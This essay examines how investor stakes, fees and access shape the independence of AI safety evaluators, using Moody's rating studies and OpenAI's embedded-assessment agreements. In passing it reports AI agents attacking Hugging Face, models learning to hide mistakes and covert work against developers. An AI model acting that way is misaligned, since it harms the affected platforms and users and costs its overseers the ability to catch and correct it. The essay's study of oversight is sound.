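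Some of this account is supported. Protos cites Forbes's reporting that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and that it could amount to 0.8% of the company, or over $7 billion at the May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that works closely with Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

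The last link, between the foundation and METR, is the weakest. METR's published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. It names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it is incomplete and includes pooled funds that pass on other people's money. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has pointed out that it must also compete with developers for staff.

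These answers rebut the claim about a payroll, but they don't address donors who own shares in Anthropic. METR's policy restricts gifts from a developer's employees, but not from its investors. Bass may also have picked the wrong donor. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn is the main funder of grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is also on METR's list.

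A donor's financial interest can be large compared with its gifts. At the May valuation, a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 2% would cost the owner of a 0.8% stake about $154 million, more than twice the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced over six months. But unlike a venture fund, a foundation can't pay the gains out to its founders, and it may support METR because it wants early warning of dangerous models, in which case a frightening report would serve its purpose. METR also has many donors, so it could probably survive the loss of any one of them.

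Another problem with Bass's argument is that it predicts opposite biases. He says that METR needs Anthropic to succeed, which should make its reports reassuring, and that the same donors profit from public fear of AI, which should make its reports alarming. Any METR report would fit one prediction or the other, so METR's published findings can't settle whether he is right.

Bak-Coleman makes a more careful case about appearances. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities help set up evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks most people would if the companies were BP and Shell and the donors were their shareholders. He also criticises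 the AEF-1 standard for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Ties to staff are easier to document. Bak-Coleman notes that one person who worked on METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there. METR still answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, which was correct because the question doesn't cover job offers. Bak-Coleman also notes that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI.

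METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that this affected the project's design and some of its judgments. For example, it gave participating companies a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. This is unusually direct evidence of influence that involves neither donors nor staff, and it comes from an evaluator that takes no fees and has no shares to sell. It also suggests that even perfect funding arrangements would leave evaluators partly dependent on developers, which decide who sees their models and on what terms.

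An evaluator's investments can also give it a financial interest in developers. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tests models and tracks the industry, keeps some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares within a diversified portfolio. It discloses these holdings and says any gains support its mission. A report that lowered the sector's share prices would slightly reduce Epoch's reserves, much as Bass says it would reduce the foundation's.

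### Pooled money

If fees are the main problem, the obvious remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund with its own administrator, like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, instead of paying their evaluators directly. Suppose six developers each contribute $10 million a year and one evaluator receives $3 million. If a developer leaves because it is angry about a report, and the administrator cuts every grant equally, the evaluator loses $500,000. It would have lost the whole $3 million if that developer had been its only client.

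The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes such a system for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect a fee from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits.

Developers can stop making voluntary contributions to a pool. If one developer provided half the money, the administrator would have the same reason to please it that an evaluator has now. Six equal contributors might also agree that audits had become too slow and expensive, and cut their funding together. A compulsory levy would prevent both problems, but it would require legislation. A pool also would not change who owns shares in the evaluators, so any developers that hold stakes would keep them.

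Taxpayers could pay instead. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, as they do with standards of measurement, through institutes that are legally independent of developers. These institutes would have to compete with developers for the same small group of experts while paying salaries that a legislature would accept. They could also come under political pressure, since a government that wants its country's AI companies to win may dislike alarming reports as much as the companies do. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and a federal clearinghouse could have the same problem.

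How long funding lasts matters as well as where it comes from. Adan and colleagues found that all 12 African evaluation projects they examined ran on time-limited resources, such as research grants and computing credits from providers. Such resources can support a good evaluation, but the team often breaks up when the funding ends. A pool that paid for one evaluation at a time would repeat this problem, and evaluators would not know whether the administrator would hire them again. Multi-year grants would give evaluators more security, but removing a bad one would take longer.

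### Letting someone else choose

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the reviewers' independence. Even if the money came from a pool, an evaluator would have reason to please a developer that could pick someone else next time. Under the clearinghouse proposal, a neutral body would therefore choose the evaluator. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without losing its next assignment, provided the developer had no say in the choice.

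The main objection to a clearinghouse is that an evaluator has less reason to spend months learning one developer's systems if it might be assigned to another developer the next year. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found that random assignment and central payment, among other changes, made reports more accurate, but learning to test a factory's emissions probably takes less time than learning how a frontier model works. Assignments of three or four years would give the evaluator longer to use what it learned, but would also let its staff grow closer to the developer's.

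Developers will also object to giving employee-like access to a firm they didn't choose, especially if it has worked for a competitor. The clearinghouse could let each developer reject one candidate without giving reasons. But if only three firms can do the work, one rejection leaves two, and every firm would know that the developer could reject it next time.

### Making somebody pay for mistakes

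Under the mandatory liability insurance that AI Frontiers has proposed, the developer would still pay, but its insurer would want an accurate estimate of the risk before setting a price.

Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damage and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year. The insurer needs $20 million a year in premiums to cover its expected payouts. If an evaluator understated the developer's risk, it might persuade the insurer that the chance was only 0.5%, and the insurer would then charge about $5 million. The insurer would lose an average of $15 million a year, so it has good reason to hire a stricter evaluator next time.

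This works well for frequent, moderate losses, such as data breaches, because insurers can compare their estimates with past claims, but advanced AI has little history of large claims. Policies also have limits. If a model caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would pay $1 billion and have no financial reason to care about the rest. The public worries most about disasters of that size. A higher limit would help, but few insurers could honour it, and those that tried might charge more than smaller developers could pay. Insurers, as large institutional investors, may also own shares in AI developers, which would bring back the problem of shared investors.

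### When several pressures add up

Supporters of ownership rules can accept most of this argument and still want to restrict stakes. They reply that an evaluator faces these pressures together, so a small one can matter even when a larger one is present.

The evaluator in the earlier example earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects it to invest another $1.5 million. Suppose publishing a harsh report would cost the evaluator one year's fees and that investment, but bring in $6 million of new work from clients who value its independence. If the developer were only a client, the evaluator would gain $1 million by publishing. Because the developer is also a shareholder, the evaluator would lose $500,000. The expected investment is less than a third of a year's fees, but it is enough to change the decision.

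If the fee were $8 million, the evaluator would lose money by publishing whether or not the developer owned shares in it. Banning stakes would then achieve nothing by itself, while replacing the fee with a pooled fund would make publishing profitable even if the developer kept its shares. A regulator would seldom know enough about an evaluator's prospects to tell which situation the evaluator was in. If fees are too large to remove quickly, that is a reason to be stricter about stakes in the meantime, because an evaluator that already depends on a developer for income is less able to resist it as a shareholder.

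## Whether owners of rating and audit firms get kinder findings

How strict a rule on stakes should be depends partly on how much ownership changes findings. Supporters of a ban expect an owner to get kinder findings, while critics who worry more about fees expect a small stake to add little bias. The best evidence comes from credit rating, with some from pollution auditing and accounting.

In a clean test, two evaluators would judge the same thing, and the company that would benefit from a good result would own part of only one of them. If they judged different things, the part-owned evaluator could look lenient just because its clients were better. The researcher would also have to find out later which judgments were right. Suppose the part-owned evaluator passes 80 of 100 models and the other passes 60. If about 80 of the models turn out to be sound, the part-owned evaluator was closer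 to the truth and was not favouring its owner.

Credit rating nearly meets both conditions. Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, both rate most US corporate bonds, and each issuer eventually repays or defaults.

### Moody's and its two largest shareholders

Moody's was part of the business information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separately listed company. Over the next decade, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway owned an average of 16.4% of Moody's, and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors 6.9%. Both also held shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

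Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than its competitors did when the issuer was a company in which one of Moody's large shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway or Davis Selected Advisors, had invested. Their 2015 working paper, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, covers 9,550 new bonds that 972 companies issued between 2001 and 2010. They classed 927 of these bonds as "related", meaning that the issuer had made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio for a year and that investor had held at least 5% of Moody's for three years.

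For each bond, the researchers compared the ratings from Moody's and S&P on a scale of 21 steps, called notches. A recession or a weak balance sheet should affect both ratings, so comparing them mostly removes its effect. After adjusting for the issuer's size, debt, profitability and industry, among other things, Moody's rated related bonds 0.467 notches higher, relative to S&P, than it rated other bonds, or nearly half a notch. Against Fitch, the third-largest agency, the advantage was 0.251 notches. S&P was no harsher on related bonds than on similar ones, so the gap came from Moody's.

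If ownership was the cause, the advantage should grow with the shareholder's interest in the issuer, and it did.

| Issuers | Moody's rating relative to S&P's, in notches |
|---|---|
| Berkshire's companies | +0.59 |
| Davis's companies | +0.45 |
| Top tenth by size of Berkshire's or Davis's stake | +0.73 |
| Other related issuers | +0.42 |
| Top tenth by length of time held | +0.74 |
| Other related issuers | +0.44 |
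| Companies linked to Moody's short-term large shareholders | +0.07 (not statistically significant) |

Eight other investors owned 5% of Moody's but did not keep that much for three years, and the companies in their portfolios did not get measurably better ratings. A developer would probably hold its stake in a start-up evaluator for longer, as Berkshire did with Moody's, because shares in start-ups are hard to sell.

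An extra notch from Moody's was associated with an interest rate 0.26 percentage points lower, so the average rating advantage would save the issuer of a typical $325 million bond about $400,000 a year. Investors seem to have accepted the ratings at face value. A higher Moody's rating came with about the same reduction in interest rate for related bonds as for other bonds, even though Berkshire and Davis disclosed their holdings in public filings. This suggests that rules relying on disclosure may not work well, though this part of the study covered only 1,618 bonds.

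The advantage was much smaller on bonds already in circulation, at about a tenth of a notch. Moody's may also have been slower to downgrade related bonds. In 398 cases where both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's timing relative to S&P was 71 days later for related bonds than for others. The working paper calls this result highly significant, but its table gives a 7% probability of seeing a difference that large by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With a delay of that length, a warning about an AI model could come after the model's release.

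### Safer companies or softer ratings?

Skill at choosing safe companies does not seem to explain the higher ratings for companies owned by Berkshire and Davis. If Moody's were just good at recognising the safe companies they chose, its ratings should have been higher both before and after its listing. Kedia and colleagues looked at companies in which the two investors had held large positions in both periods. Before the listing, Moody's rated these companies' new bonds 0.09 notches higher relative to S&P, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once the investors had become long-term owners of Moody's, the advantage was 0.49 notches.

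Moody's might instead have learned more about these companies through the shared investor, which could have made its higher ratings more accurate. None of the related new bonds defaulted within two years, so the researchers tested this with two other measures instead of actual defaults. One was an estimate of each issuer's chance of default, based on its debts and the value of its assets. The other was the price of insurance against default, which should move more when a rating change contains new information. Neither gave significant evidence that Moody's knew more about related companies.

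These checks could easily have missed a real information advantage, because only about 34 of the 1,703 rating changes in the insurance test were made by Moody's to related companies. The study is therefore good evidence that Moody's was kinder to its shareholders' companies, but much weaker evidence that the kinder ratings were mistaken.

Fees could also explain part of the result, because issuers pay for their ratings. The main calculations adjust for an issuer's size and industry but not for how much business it gave Moody's, and some of Berkshire's companies may have been especially valuable clients. But fees alone wouldn't obviously explain why the advantage was larger where Berkshire or Davis had a bigger stake.

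Moody's told the Financial Times that who owns its shares doesn't affect its ratings and that it keeps its analysts separate from its commercial staff. Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, acknowledged to Emory Business that the study doesn't prove deliberate favouritism, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke."

This bias could have arisen without anyone ordering it. Buffett told the US commission on the financial crisis that he did not know how Moody's assigns ratings. But analysts could find out what Berkshire owned, and a former employee testified that Moody's rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and share options. If the bias arose this way, an AI developer that kept a promise never to discuss findings with its evaluator could still get kinder findings.

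A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, compared the ratings of Berkshire's companies with an estimate of what they would have been without the tie, and also found that Moody's persistently inflated them. Because it studied the same agency and shareholder, it strengthens the evidence about Moody's but doesn't show that the problem exists elsewhere. The evidence on S&P is thinner because only Goldman Sachs held a large stake in its parent company for long enough to count, and only for three quarters. The published article describes the sign of bias at S&P as weak.

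There is less evidence on companies that own part of the agency that rates them, partly because regulators have discouraged such arrangements. When Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy the rating agency Duff and Phelps in 1984, the Federal Reserve ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings. Moody's, however, rated Berkshire, its largest shareholder. McIntyre (2009) reported in *Buffett & Berkshire* that Moody's cut Berkshire's rating two notches from the top grade in April 2009, so owning a large stake does not always prevent a downgrade. But other agencies had already put Berkshire on watch for a possible downgrade, and Moody's would have looked odd if it had kept the top rating for much longer.

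### Moody's after its listing

Moody's became more generous to issuers in general after 2000. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) examines this change, and an earlier version (2013) gives the figures. Moody's ratings averaged 0.302 notches below S&P's on 5,722 new bonds from 1995 to 1999, but 0.286 notches above on 2,783 new bonds from 2001 to 2005. S&P's ratings showed no comparable change.

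Moody's was especially generous to its most valuable clients, which were large issuers and companies that sold many structured products, the complex securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that the higher ratings predicted defaults better. They argue that Moody's gave these ratings because the listing gave its managers shares and options whose value depended directly on the rating business, so they chased revenue. The 0.467-notch advantage for Berkshire's and Davis's companies was in addition to this general loosening, since it compares them with other issuers in the same years.

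This second study concerns ordinary shareholders who want profits from a firm whose clients pay for its ratings, not any of the four ties between developers and evaluators. A venture-backed evaluator could loosen its standards for the same reason even if no developer or developer's investor owned shares in it. The researchers caution that they studied one event at one company, and that something else might have changed at Moody's around 2000. They could largely rule out stiffer competition from Fitch as the explanation, because Moody's also became more generous in industries where that competition had changed least.

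### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on auditors' fees. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must have their pollution audited every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

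The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

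Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups' audit reports with something close to the truth.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
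| Engineers' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors needed certificates that they renewed every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

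Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reform, so the result isn't explained by better auditors joining the reformed system. Plants under the reform also cut their pollution, mostly the dirtiest ones, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. The bonuses probably helped, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The experiment tested fees, assignment and checking, but not ownership or any of the four ties.

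The researchers also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This study and the Gujarat study support the critics who think fees matter most, but they don't show that fees matter more than shares, because neither measured both.

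### Private equity in accounting

Private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have recently bought into many accounting firms. By the end of September 2026, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) had counted direct private equity stakes in 46 firms that audit public-interest entities, such as listed companies and banks.

The argument that such owners improve audits resembles the one about an evaluator's credibility. The buyout group Cinven acquired 60% of Grant Thornton's UK firm in 2024, at a valuation of about £1.5 billion for the whole firm. In The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton’s UK boss defends private equity ownership* (2026), the firm's chief executive, Malcolm Gomersall, argues that Cinven will eventually have to sell and that nobody will buy an auditor with an awful reputation. His argument is more convincing for Cinven than for a developer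 with a 5% stake in an evaluator. Cinven's holding is worth about £900 million, and Grant Thornton says it won't audit companies in which Cinven has invested, so Cinven has no company of its own to protect from a harsh audit. But Cinven could still benefit from lenient audits that keep clients happy, and it needs the firm's reputation to last only until the sale, while a bad audit can take years to come to light.

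Grant Thornton recuses itself from auditing companies that share its investor, Cinven, but this rule has been difficult to apply. Gomersall said that complex ownership structures make it unclear how far the restrictions extend. In one case, the firm consulted the accounting regulator, which agreed that the potential client was in a "grey area", and the firm turned the work down.

Abramova and Barrios (2025), in *Financializing the Professions*, linked more than 3,600 private equity deals from 1999 to 2024 to data on hiring, mergers and audit prices. Investment rose sharply after 2020. After a fund invested, firms grew faster, earned more from non-audit work and charged more to audit employee benefit plans. These results don't show whether audits became more or less accurate. More income from other services might make a firm more reluctant to upset clients who buy them, but higher audit fees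 might pay for more careful work.

Audit clients are optimistic about private equity ownership of audit firms. In a 2025 survey of American and British companies by Source Global Research, the second most important reason for welcoming it was that the new owners would have more incentive to deliver high-quality audits. But these clients are the companies being audited, and they may not mean the same thing by quality as the investors who rely on the audits.

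### What carries over to AI

None of this research offers a direct measurement of the tie that a developer creates by buying shares in its own evaluator.

| Evidence | Which tie it covers | Same thing judged twice? | Truth observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's and its shareholders' companies | Shared investor | Yes | No; indirect estimates only |
| Moody's downgrade of Berkshire | Client owns part of its evaluator | Yes, but a single case | No |
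| Moody's before and after its listing | None | Yes | Partly |
| Gujarat | None; fees, assignment and checks | Yes | Yes |
| Private equity in accounting | None, if firms decline to audit their owners' companies | No | No |

There is no evidence here on an evaluator that judges its owner's rivals, or on evaluators' staff who own shares in a developer.

There are reasons to expect a larger bias when a developer owns part of its evaluator. If Berkshire owned 10% of a typical issuer, its share of the issuer's $400,000 annual savings would be $40,000, which is negligible for a company of Berkshire's size. Moody's still rated such issuers more favorably. A developer facing a delayed release has far more money at stake and deals with its evaluator directly. Kedia and colleagues also expect more bias in ratings of structured products than of ordinary bonds, because structured products are harder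 to understand and usually have a rating from only one agency. AI evaluations share both features. The methods are new, so an evaluator has more room to choose among defensible conclusions, and often no second evaluator has tested the same model with the same access.

On the other hand, Moody's risked little by granting a favour as small as half a notch, which few people would notice. An evaluator that passed a dangerous model might be ruined if the model then caused a disaster, so it may resist pressure over its most serious findings. Rating agencies also had less to fear from a damaged reputation than AI evaluators do. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that the agencies prospered, whether or not their ratings were any good, because regulations required banks and insurers to hold highly rated bonds. AI evaluators don't yet have much of this protection, but they will gain some as laws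 such as Illinois's begin to require audits.

Researchers can't simply repeat the Moody's study with AI evaluators, because AI evaluations have no outcome measure comparable to a bond default rate. If a model passes its evaluation and nothing goes wrong for a year, its safeguards may have been sound, nobody capable may have tried to break them, or the developer may have fixed a flaw before anyone could exploit it. The sample would also be small, since the 75 system cards described earlier cite only about 166 evaluations by outsiders, on many different questions.

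### A test for AI evaluators

Researchers could make up for the missing default rate by planting flaws themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, and such a body would be well placed to run such a study.

Developers would give the organisers copies of models due for evaluation. The organisers would tamper with some of them, for example by making a safeguard fail in long conversations. Each copy would go to two evaluators, one part-owned by the model's developer and one with no developer among its shareholders. Neither the evaluators nor the developer's staff who dealt with them would know which copies had planted flaws, so the usual pressures would apply. The organisers would reveal the flaws before the developer decided whether to release the model.

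A part-owned evaluator might miss more flaws just because it was less skilled, so every evaluator would also test neutral models, from universities or other organisations that don't compete with the owner. Suppose the part-owned evaluators found 60% of the serious flaws in their owners' models and 80% of those in the neutral models, while the other evaluators found 75% and 80% in the same two groups. The part-owned evaluators did 20 percentage points worse on their owners' models than on the neutral ones. The other evaluators did 5 points worse, so 5 of the 20 points would reflect flaws that were harder for everyone to find, and the remaining 15 would be attributed to ownership.

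The study would need to be larger to detect a smaller bias. The next table assumes that evaluators find 80% of flaws when ownership plays no part, and that the study has an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. A flaw counts once for each evaluator that looks for it.

| Bias due to ownership | Flaws in each of the four groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | About 140 | About 570 |
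| 10 percentage points | About 540 | About 2,200 |
| 5 percentage points | About 2,100 | About 8,400 |

With ten flaws in each copy, detecting a 20-point bias would take about 57 evaluations, or somewhat more because results from the same copy would tend to be correlated. The industry could do that many in a year or two. Detecting a 5-point bias would take about 840, far more than today's few dozen evaluators could do.

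The organisers should plant both minor and serious flaws, because a biased evaluator might leave out only those that would delay a release. They should also send out unaltered copies of models made by the owner's rivals. If part-owned evaluators reported more problems in these copies than other evaluators did, that would be evidence that they judge the owner's competitors more harshly.

Developers choose which evaluators to invest in, and they may prefer firms that already agree with them. The organisers could account for this by testing the same evaluators before and after a developer invests, as the Moody's researchers did with the listing. Better still, a developer that wanted to invest in several similar evaluators could choose by lottery which to fund first. To compare the effect of shares with that of fees, the organisers could have a central fund pay for half of the evaluations and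 developers pay for the rest, but this would need a much larger study.

A quicker experiment could test only for bias in how analysts interpret results. Analysts at part-owned evaluators would grade identical transcripts, randomly labelled as coming from the owner's model or another developer's. This might take a few weeks and would need no unreleased models, but it would miss any bias in which tests the evaluator chose to run.

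Evaluators might behave better because they knew somebody was planting flaws. In Gujarat, auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at plants still under the old system. The planted-flaw study could therefore underestimate the bias when nobody is checking. The same reaction would make planted flaws useful as a permanent safeguard, whoever owned the evaluators.

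## Whether a stake gets an evaluator more access

Even a somewhat biased evaluator could be worth having if its ties to a developer let it see what nobody else can. Supporters of stakes expect ownership to bring cooperation, and the cooperation evaluators mostly want is access to unreleased models, training records and the staff who understand both. Goodfire is the most informative case so far. Anthropic bought shares in it, while OpenAI considered buying the whole company and then gave Goodfire's researchers access without a purchase.

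### Goodfire's investors and the sale that didn't happen

Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025. It put in $1 million, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Amodei said at the time that the investment reflected how important Anthropic considered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations do so that people can control it better.

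Anthropic's $1 million can't have bought much of Goodfire. If every investor in the round paid the same price per share, Anthropic got less than 2%, because Goodfire was worth more than the $50 million it had just raised. If Goodfire sold a fifth of its shares in the round, which would be fairly typical, Anthropic got 0.4%.

In February 2026, Goodfire raised more money at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) gives the amount as $150 million in its text, not the $125 million in its headline. Menlo Ventures invested again and Eric Schmidt joined, and both have also backed Anthropic. Anthropic is not among the named investors, though the list ends with "and others". If Anthropic did not invest in this round, its percentage stake in Goodfire fell.

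That summer, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI executive reportedly proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. No sale followed, partly because Goodfire hoped to have several developers as customers. On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

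At $5 billion, a 0.4% stake would have brought Anthropic about $20 million, or 0.002% of its own valuation in May. Any contractual rights that came with the shares would matter far more than the money. Published accounts of the investment include the amount and Amodei's reason for it, but not whether Anthropic has voting rights, a board observer, access to Goodfire's research plans or a right of first refusal. Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic had the chance to match OpenAI's offer.

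The same accounts mention no joint project with Anthropic and no access to its Claude models tied to the investment. The partners Goodfire highlighted in February were Mayo Clinic, Arc Institute and Prima Mente, all for work in biology and medicine. Goodfire may still have special access to Claude under a confidential agreement. The lack of public evidence matters because Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is the clearest known case where a stake could have given an evaluator access to the shareholder's own models. Anthropic gave the widest access it is known to have given any evaluator to METR, which has no shares to sell.

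### Contract work or assessment?

OpenAI calls all four organisations assessors, but Goodfire's job looks different from the others. Passages of OpenAI's announcement, quoted in November 2026 by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, give Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" and its primary audience as OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's staff will use the company's software to read signals inside a model while it trains. If they see signs that the model is learning to hide its mistakes, for instance, they can tell the OpenAI team, which can change the training. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but its announced task doesn't include a public verdict on whether OpenAI's safeguards work. Mowshowitz wrote that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

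Companies often give contractors deep access without buying shares in them, because contractors need it to do their work. OpenAI gets a better product when Goodfire sees more. A developer has mixed feelings about showing an auditor the same material, since the auditor might publish something that delays a release. Goodfire's access is therefore weak evidence of how much access an auditor could get, whether or not the developer owns shares in the auditor.

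Goodfire's role also makes Anthropic's stake less worrying, as long as the results stay private. The stake would be more worrying if OpenAI used Goodfire's work to reassure the public, and OpenAI has come close to doing that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the embedded assessments "support our commitments" under the White House Accord to have outsiders assess its safety controls. If Goodfire helped debug a training run and later judged the finished model, it would be checking its own work, regardless of who owned it.

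### The terms of the four agreements

The table compares the agreements based on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press reports. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training.

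| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's stake | None known | None (non-profit) | None (non-profit) | Anthropic, reportedly $1 million |
| Payment from OpenAI | Not reported | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Not reported |
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
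| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Training runs, seen from inside the model |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
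| Publication | Two public reports | Findings, under OpenAI's general terms | One report, on released models only | Some findings, but mainly for internal use |
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| OpenAI's say over people | Chooses which employees Apollo may interview | Not reported | Approves Transluce's embedded staff | Not reported |

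Apollo's access depends on details that a table leaves out. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but it has agreed not to withhold material just because it looks bad. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. Apollo could report this if the system's logs showed a gap. If Apollo had no access to the logs and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

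Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

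METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz notes that METR had also asked to examine internal incidents. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since neither company explains what "deep access" includes.

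These terms are still much better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI was about to release, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its post to OpenAI "for review and approval". OpenAI's guidelines also determined which recommendations were in scope. In the summer of 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got two days on site at first and six in the end, a total of at most 18 working days. Apollo's six people will have a total of about 500 working days over four months. As far as anyone has reported, no developer bought shares in METR or Apollo to bring about this change.

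### The access that Altman promised

Many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman pledged in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports their main complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow and only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of problems that no one thought to mention in an interview. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation before the company fired him, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable"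 to an employee's.

Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had seemed to invite such a check in September. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) describes a document in which OpenAI asks assessors to examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that a developer is managing a risk adequately. One of the document's questions is whether staff met the conditions in those arguments.

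OpenAI explains that embedded evaluations don't yet have standards. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims. The explanation is reasonable for a first attempt, but there were also no standards when Altman made his promise.

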